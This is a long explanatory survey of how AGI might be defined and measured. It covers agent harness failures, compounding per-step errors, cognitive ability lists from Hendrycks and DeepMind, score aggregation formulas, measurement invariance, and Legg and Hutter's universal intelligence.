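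A loop that loses the goal is harder to spot, because each step can look sensible. For example, the agent might open the login function, tidy some nearby code, and submit code that still makes the wasted query. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) traces such failures to poor records of what the task requires, what the agent has done and what it has found out. Existing harnesses keep these records in the same growing conversation as the work itself. Shortening that conversation can make things worse. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes how a harness can cut a safety rule from the start of a conversation because the rule has not come up since. A tester can check for a lost goal by setting each stage of the repair as a separate short task. An agent that passes every stage but fails the whole repair has the abilities and tools, but can't keep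 them directed at one goal.

When the infrastructure is too slow or too small, an agent may be unable to finish a task because it runs out of time or because the computer shuts down the tests for using too much memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one model in one harness with six different allowances of computing resources. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark on which agents write and run programs. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons, compared with 0.5% with no limits, and the score was 6 percentage points lower.

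Those breakdowns explain only part of the difference. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, breakdowns became rarer but scores hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, scores rose faster than breakdowns fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The hardware partly determines what the benchmark measures, since tight limits favor an agent that writes efficient code and generous limits favor one that uses resource-intensive tools.

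Slow or costly serving can also lower quality even when nothing breaks. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long delays were making the program seem frozen. To users, this fix for slowness looked like a loss of reasoning ability. They soon reported that the program felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

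Outside a planned experiment, several faults can occur at once. The reduced reasoning, the memory bug and a new instruction to keep answers short affected different users of Claude Code at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline in quality. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

Language models can't yet reliably identify why an agent failed. The best model that Bi and colleagues tried on its own, GPT-5.1, was right for only 18% of the failures they collected. Accuracy rose to between 28% and 54% when they had a model check each step against specific conditions, such as whether an action matched the purpose the agent had just stated.

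Testers also need a rule for runs with more than one error. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, locates the failure at the first subtask the agent didn't complete, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Bi and colleagues instead choose the error that best explains the bad outcome, which may be a later one. If an agent searches with the wrong command and later stops too soon, testers could attribute the failure to the interface under the first rule and to the whole system under the second.

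Even a correct diagnosis of an agent's failure can be hard to assign to one dimension. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) traced 55.8% of agents' problems to planning, mostly because the agents had overlooked or oversimplified a requirement. Only 5.6% came from a technical challenge that the model couldn't solve. A model that overlooks a requirement in its own input shows a weakness in reasoning, so these planning failures can't be blamed only on the software around it.

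### How small errors compound

The Django repair takes about ten steps, but larger jobs can take hundreds. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and all *t* steps have to be right, it succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. At 0.99 per step, it would succeed at about 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). At 0.999 per step, it would succeed at about 90% of them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps when the single-step accuracy *p* is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999. This improvement of less than one percentage point looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success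 rate.

Both formulas assume that errors are independent, that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant. They gave models a list that matched words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models needed no plan and no outside knowledge. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the history contained the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the history, later answers got worse. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models trained to reason before answering.

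An agent is more likely to complete a long task if it can correct its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its success rate over 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% without repairs. In the Django repair, the agent can recover because it can run the tests. Its reliability over a long task therefore depends on how well it reasons at each step, on its interfaces, and on the metacognition to act on the feedback it gets through them.

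Chen, Wang and Qu call the independence of errors a useful starting assumption, but not an established law. They cite Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The collapses weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context window was, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Nobody can yet reliably predict when a collapse will happen.

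### Memory or tool, ability or interface

Some parts of an agent could belong to either of two dimensions. For example, a searchable notebook in which the agent saves what it learns serves as memory, but the agent has to call a search tool to use it, much as it would to search the web. Sumers and colleagues classify such cases by how much the agent controls the resource and how closely the parts depend on each other. Wikipedia is outside the agent because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as memory. By this rule, the notebook is memory and Django's public documentation is part of the environment, even if the agent reads both with the same command.

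Under this rule, Sumers and colleagues count running code as internal reasoning if it happens on the agent's own virtual machine, and as an external action if it happens on an outside machine. An agent that can't run tests would lack either an internal ability or an interface, depending on where the tests would have run, although the failure looks the same. Sumers and colleagues add that engineers may choose whichever description they find useful, provided they use it consistently. That is good enough for building an agent, but a definition of AGI needs a firmer rule, because the same system could pass a memory test with its notebook and fail without it.

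Later writers disagree about whether such a notebook is enough. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) treats memory as a normal part of an agent, in a separate unit outside the model. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, see external memory as a weakness. In their view, an agent that can look up new information still doesn't have a consistent set of beliefs that it revises when the evidence changes. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA more narrowly, for lacking separate rules for updating facts, which should last until better evidence replaces them, and memories of single events, which can fade.

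Vision is also hard to classify, because developers build it in two ways. In some agents, a separate program describes each picture in words and the model reasons about the description. Vision is then easiest to treat as an interface, and any detail missing from the description is lost. Other models take in the image directly, so seeing and reasoning are parts of one process, and vision looks more like an ability. A tester can detect a vision problem in either design. If the Django complaint came with a screenshot, the tester could give the agent the picture in one run and an accurate written description in another. An agent that succeeds only with the description has a problem with vision.

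### Whether joining the parts is the unsolved problem

A system might have every part on the list and still not work as a whole. Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, argued that this was the real obstacle to AGI. Researchers had developed capabilities such as image and speech recognition separately, and getting them to work together was an open problem that might require redesigning them completely. On this view, adding abilities one by one will not produce AGI without a design for the whole system.

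This claim is now too strong for short tasks, since programming agents already combine reading, reasoning, memory and tools in repairs like the Django one. But there is evidence for a more limited version. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older cognitive architectures with modern agents and found that many of the old mechanisms have reappeared, usually in separate systems and often without a connection between them. When Soar can't decide what to do, it sets up a smaller problem, solves it, and turns the solution into a new rule so that it won't get stuck there again. Modern agents can diagnose errors, try a fix in a protected copy, or learn from failure, but Fan and Lan found none that joined these steps as Soar does.

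Their comparison depends on one person's provisional judgments, and they don't claim that adding the missing connections would make agents perform better. They also dropped one of their six suspected gaps after finding that a recent system, GraSP, had already closed it, so some of these gaps may need only ordinary engineering. Sumers and colleagues imagined a more radical solution, in which a future model would learn through training to simulate memory, planning and decisions within itself, so nobody would have to join the parts.

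Other recent surveys have used divisions of this kind mainly to organize research and locate faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls CoALA a "design language" for analyzing agents and finding what they lack. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses six headings and lists learning, environments and groups of agents separately from the core components. Bi and colleagues sort failures into reasoning, control flow and action, which roughly correspond to the internal dimension, the whole-system sense and the interface dimension, respectively. Chen, Wang and Qu separate three things that people often confuse: how much text a model can take in, how many steps a task needs, and whether a system remembers anything afterwards. They consider it an open question how much of an agent's success on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

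If combining abilities is a separate problem, testing each ability on its own can miss it. A system might match people on tests of reasoning, memory and perception, and still lose track of a repair that needs all three.

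## Definitions by cognitive abilities alone

Researchers who define AGI by abilities alone accept that risk. They keep the internal dimension of the three-part framework, leave out the robots, servers and chips, and test each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind: an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth across many kinds of thinking, and proficiency means depth in each. The paper turns this definition into a score on which 100% is AGI.

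### The case for measuring only the mind

Other measures of AGI include things besides intelligence. The iPhone earns billions of dollars without being intelligent, so earnings can't be the test. Intelligence also doesn't require a body, since someone who loses the use of both hands can think as well as before. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore leave motor skills and touch out of their definition.

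Testing abilities separately also makes it harder for a strength in one to mask a weakness in another. An agent with no lasting memory can finish a week-long repair if its harness gives it the whole project again every morning, and it would get full marks if only the finished repair were tested. Testing its recall of the previous day's work would reveal the lack of lasting memory.

A definition like this doesn't directly describe what work an AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score doesn't predict how much of the economy AI will automate, because they test general abilities rather than the specialized know-how of, say, a tax lawyer. They use another name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

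### How psychologists arrived at a list of abilities

Anyone can write a list of abilities, and an AI developer might write one that favors its own product. Psychologists have a method for deriving such a list from data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers long argued about general intelligence with little reference to this psychological research, even though it includes a definition of the term.

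Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce the correlations between scores on different tests. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with general knowledge scores than with paper folding scores. Factor analysis would probably find a verbal factor and a spatial factor here. Those two would also be correlated, which suggests a more general factor behind both.

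For a single factor, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the model as

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is a person's score on test *i* and *ξ* is that person's level on the hidden factor. The constant *α<sub>i</sub>* reflects how easy the test is, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or tiredness. The factor loading, *λ<sub>i</sub>*, is the amount by which the score rises when the factor rises by one unit. If all the variables are on a standard scale and two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, their scores should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings that best explain them. Nobody observes the factor itself. Psychologists name it after looking at which tests load on it.

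Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarizes about a century of such analyses in three levels. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (knowledge already acquired). The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items belong together. Almost all major individually administered IQ tests now follow this scheme, at least roughly. Some psychologists criticize the theory, but no rival theory of human abilities is supported by more data.

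A list with this origin can't be trimmed to suit a particular AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts that as a major strength, because a system can't pass by excelling on a favorable subset. It also notes two gaps. A system could have breadth across many domains without being able to cope with new conditions in any of them, and the definition doesn't specify whether a system has to use an ability unprompted or only when a tester asks for it.

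### Ten abilities and two models

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten of their own, each worth 10% of the total score, and divided each 10% among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

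| Ability | Example of a test item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying six bags of them | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips inside a can are moldy | 0% | 7% |
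| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
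| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the items are easy for people. The Napoleon question has a false premise, and the right response is to reject it. Both models scored zero on this part of memory retrieval because they often made things up. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, which tests whether it can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. On speed, both models earned full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but zero on the other seven tests, including reaction time and comparing two images.

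GPT-5's scores are uneven. More than half of its points (29 of 57) come from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which a model can learn from huge amounts of text. It has no points for storing new memories, because its training ended before anyone used it. The table also understates the unevenness, since no ability can earn more than 10%, however far the model surpasses people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes in elementary math. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI in five to eight years and wants this unevenness fixed first.

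The total of 57% is less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues described tasks, gave examples, and left each grader to use the best tests available at the time, so they expect different graders to arrive at different scores. Without a fixed benchmark, a company can't train its model on a test that doesn't exist yet, and a model that has mastered one set of questions still has to handle rephrased ones. But two graders could differ by several points, and the paper gives no margin of error. Hendrycks and colleagues also didn't give the whole battery to a sample of well-educated adults, so nobody knows what an actual adult would score. They say 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every area, which is a higher standard than having a college degree.

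Separate benchmarks give a better idea of the gaps. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom also worked on the definition, report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test where people average 88.9%. The best models of the time were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing videos of physically possible events from videos of impossible ones. GPT-5 also gave false answers to over 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, although Anthropic's models did much better. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needed a breakthrough.

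Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but they lack comparable scores. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the original two models. In the 2025 essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers later recirculated the essay, Khoja added that the latest models had strengthened this forecast, but gave no scores for them.

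### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticized earlier efforts, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties, and draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores.

Eight of the faculties are basic:

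- perception, which extracts information from sights, sounds and text
- generation, which produces text, speech, movements and computer actions
- attention, which focuses on what matters
- learning, which acquires knowledge and skills
- memory, which keeps them over time
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions
- metacognition, in the narrow sense of monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
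- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an unhelpful response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones at once. Including them partly addresses the concern that separate tests miss whether a system can combine its abilities, although a short problem-solving test is still much easier than keeping a long repair on track.

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that no model has trained on them. An outside party should check both the tasks and the results. In the second, the baseline group of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. In the third, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. For example, a system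 that outscores 620 of 1,000 people on memory is at the 62nd percentile for that faculty. The system's percentiles on all ten faculties make up its profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe what some profiles would mean, but they don't set a threshold for AGI. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real situations. One above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

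Most people in the sample would fail a standard that required them to match the median on all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it on all ten (0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.001). Human abilities are correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but it is still well under half. A system that met the standard would therefore be more evenly capable than most people, and an AI that fell slightly short on one faculty would fail.

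The published profiles describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues couldn't have measured real ones properly, because good tests for several faculties didn't exist. They announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One of the four grand prizes went to a test of metacognition called GAUGE, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026). GAUGE compares a model's confidence in its answers with their accuracy, then checks whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. A model may report its doubts accurately but answer anyway, which shows that it can monitor its thinking but not control it.

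*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), by other researchers, uses a different method to estimate eight kinds of ability in a range of real AI systems. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. The systems differed more in their general level than in the shape of their profiles. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest areas for most systems. The weakest included planning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. The estimates are on a statistical scale rather than in human percentiles, so they can be used to identify each system's relative weaknesses but not to compare it with a high-school graduate.

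### What belongs on the list

Both lists have ten items, but they don't match. Speed counts for a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they want testers to record it for every task. Leaving speed out of the first definition would change GPT-5's score to 60% (54 of 90 possible points). Speed is hard to classify for the same reason that infrastructure was in the three-part framework. A faster chip can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed, but a system that needs six hours for a one-minute problem is plainly less useful.

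The lists also give different weight to knowledge. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing make up 30% of the score on the first list, while planning makes up 1% and theory of mind 2%. In DeepMind's framework, knowledge of facts is only one part of memory, and attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are each separate categories. A model trained mainly on text would probably look stronger on the first list than on DeepMind's, even if both had excellent tests.

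Of the abilities on DeepMind's list, generation fits a cognitive definition least well. It includes controlling a robot body, operating a computer and using tools, all of which Feng and colleagues put in the interface dimension instead. Burnell and colleagues try to separate ability from interface by limiting generation to carrying out actions and leaving the choice of action to reasoning and planning. But carrying out an action still depends on equipment, so on a literal reading, a chatbot would have a gap in its profile if it weren't connected to a robot arm. Including these abilities fits DeepMind's broader policy of testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. The other list isn't purely mental either, since it gives points for a natural-sounding voice and for moving a mouse pointer quickly.

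Neither list includes creativity as a separate item, though Feng and colleagues required it for their highest level of AGI. Burnell and colleagues explain that people disagree about whether a new idea is good, and that creativity depends partly on flexible thinking and knowledge, which their tests do cover. Observer quotes Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as expecting AGI to have "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions. If he is right, a system could do well on all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still lack this creativity.

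### Adding up uneven scores

A single score is easier to report than a profile, but it depends on how much each part counts. These weights can be unintended. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody argued that it should. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately give their ten abilities equal weights, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

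The larger dispute is about whether strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's ten scores, written as fractions of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 0.57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. If the score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 0.1, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 0.57 to 0.58, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 0.49.

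Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what has been learned, so a system with one disabled part may do badly at many things. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare the mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati's solution is a different formula, which starts from the generalized mean:

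*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far high scores can offset low ones. When *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. With still lower values, it approaches the lowest score on the list. Fourati doesn't choose a single *p*, but averages over the range from −1 to 1:

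coherence score = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> *M<sub>p</sub>* d*p*

By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the final 57%, but this makes little difference.

The treatment of zeros makes a much bigger difference. A score of 0 would reduce the result to 0 whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 0.000001. The result depends heavily on this floor, although the paper describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% with this floor (16% with Fourati's slightly higher inputs), but it would be about 39% with a floor of 0.01. The same change would raise the coherence score from about 23% to about 36% on the final scores. Hendrycks and colleagues graded in whole percentage points, so their method can't distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth of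 it, and much of the coherence score depends on that difference.

A strict formula is also sensitive to how finely the list divides the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the storage of long-term memories from their retrieval. If they had treated the two as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would have been 54% instead of 0. DeepMind lists a single faculty for memory and another for learning. Dividing the abilities further lowers the scores. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score fell from 60% to nearly 0 because of zeros for rhythm, music and the sounds of words. The arithmetic mean changes much less, rising only from 57% to 61% if the two kinds of memory are merged.

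Fourati supports the new measure by comparing its scores with benchmark results. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-5's 24% on the new measure is closer to those results than 58% is. GPT-4 scores 7% on the new measure, close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. This evidence is weak because there is no reason to expect a percentage of human abilities to equal a percentage of puzzles solved, and somebody could find a benchmark to match almost any number.

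The two sides disagree less about AGI than these figures suggest. No ability can score above 100%, so all these means reach 100% only when all ten abilities do. The formulas differ only in how they score systems short of AGI. The arithmetic mean measures how much of the list a system has covered, while the stricter means reflect how badly its worst gaps might hold it back. The choice matters most when someone sets a target below 100%. Under the arithmetic mean, a system could reach the 95% in Khoja's forecast with full marks in nine abilities and half marks in storing memories. A simple remedy is to set a minimum for each ability alongside the total, which would avoid both the hidden gap and the arbitrary floor.

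### Whether a theory about people fits machines

All of these calculations assume that the scores mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, which Sühr and colleagues deny. Psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular population, and the scores may mean nothing outside it. The SAT, a college admission test for older teenagers, tells you little about a six-year-old. A heart rate monitor may show a number when attached to a robot arm, even though the robot has no pulse. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and treats applying Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models as a possible category error.

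Sühr and colleagues state the condition that a test would have to meet, which psychologists call measurement invariance:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*F* is the distribution of scores on the test, *ξ* is the hidden ability, *y* is a particular level of it, and *g* is the test-taker's group. Test-takers with the same level of ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In the earlier equation, each test should therefore have the same loadings, constant and spread of random error in both groups. If the loadings differ between people and language models, the test measures something different in each.

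Some of GPT-5's results suggest that the condition fails. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test, shows a pattern of shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes it. People with normal eyesight see the shapes easily but find the rule hard to work out, so the test measures their reasoning. Most people beat the models of 2025 on the picture version. But Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and overtook most people, when given the puzzles as written descriptions. They infer that the picture version was testing the models' vision more than their reasoning. The descriptions may also have made the puzzles easier by identifying the relevant shapes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate vision from reasoning. But it does suggest that a low score on Raven's test doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

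Working memory scores can be similarly misleading. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks for remembering and rearranging short lists of words and digits. GPT-5 could handle much longer documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that this improvement is counted under reading instead. Short lists are a useful test for people, who can hold only a few items in mind, but they are too easy to show important differences between models.

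Sühr and colleagues' own detailed example is about personality tests, where the problem is worse. A questionnaire might ask whether you are talkative and later whether you are quiet. Some language models tend to agree with both. The two answers cancel out in the scoring, so the model gets a middling score, much like an average person's, even though it has no consistent personality. Ability tests are less prone to this error because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve problems such as those in algebra.

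Defenders of ability-based definitions can also make a more modest claim, that a system can do the tasks psychologists use to sample each human ability. This claim is only about performance, so it can be true whatever produces the performance. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this position. Their framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it, and they expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines and that machines will have other abilities of their own. They already treat text as a separate sense, because a language model receives it directly, while people take in written words through their eyes or fingertips. They ask that an AGI understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it.

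The modest claim that the scores record only which tasks a system can do is enough for a definition, but it brings ability-based definitions closer to task-based ones, because "reasoning" becomes a label for a group of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to find out whether AI systems possess "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". Claiming that they do requires the evidence that Sühr and colleagues ask for. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers, and the two are compatible if readers take the 57% score as a summary of tests passed rather than an amount of human-like intelligence.

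Another reply is that AI abilities are also correlated with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found many capabilities of AI systems to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. This looks like a general factor, but it could reflect a developer's budget, since larger training runs improve most skills at once. The correlation also doesn't show that the abilities below the general level divide up in AI systems as they do in people.

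None of these replies removes a limitation of factor analysis itself. It finds abilities by looking at how test-takers differ, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Practically every adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa, so a test of this would give everyone the same score and correlate with nothing. This ability, called object permanence, therefore has no place in a theory of adult differences, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* found that it was among the weakest areas of the AI systems it measured. A list based on human differences is most likely to miss the abilities that people take for granted, which may be the ones that machines lack.

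Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding questions about common sense and physically impossible videos. Burnell and colleagues require some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts. It checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

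Sühr and colleagues would prefer tests designed for AI. Thousands of models are now available, so researchers could run a factor analysis on the models' own scores to see which abilities emerge. This would better show how models differ, but it would have the same limitation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, an ability researchers knew to test for because people have it. If every other model had also scored zero, the analysis would not have found this ability.

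## Definitions by performance on tasks and benchmarks

Proposals for defining AGI by tasks range from a formula that covers every task a computer could simulate to a measure of how long the tasks an AI can do would take a person. None of them requires a list of abilities that fits both people and machines.

### The case for ignoring what is inside

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence only by outward behavior because nobody can directly observe understanding in a machine or in another person. They discuss the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle argued that a computer could likewise seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that a broad enough test will detect understanding if it affects what a system can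 do. If it has no measurable effect, they argue, it has no practical importance, and it isn't clear what the word means.

Different mechanisms can also perform the same tasks. Morris and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI* that today's language models succeed without learning as people do. A definition that required human-like learning would have excluded these models before anyone tested them. Morris and colleagues add that better methods for studying how neural networks work internally may one day make definitions based on internal processes practical.

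The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, however inefficient it was. Their view is easier to accept because nobody could build a table that large. A real machine has limited memory, so one that copes with a huge variety of unfamiliar situations can't have stored all the answers in advance.

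The argument works only if the tests are varied. A single repair of the Django bug can't show whether a model used reasoning or memory, but the disguised tasks of Chen and colleagues could, without anyone looking inside the model.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part mathematically. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

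The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

*E* is the set of all environments *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have much lower complexity than a trillion random digits because a very short program can print the zeros. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

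There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add 2, but it also fits a complicated formula that gives 58, and only 10 counts as correct.

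Suppose that just two environments existed. One is a game that rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons, with a complexity of 3 bits, and the other is chess, with 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A chess program that earns the full reward at chess but nothing in the button game scores

(1/8 × 0) + (1/1024 × 1) ≈ 0.001

A small learning program that keeps a record of its recent moves and their rewards might earn 0.8 in the button game and nothing at chess:

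(1/8 × 0.8) + (1/1024 × 0) = 0.1

The learner's score is about 100 times higher. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

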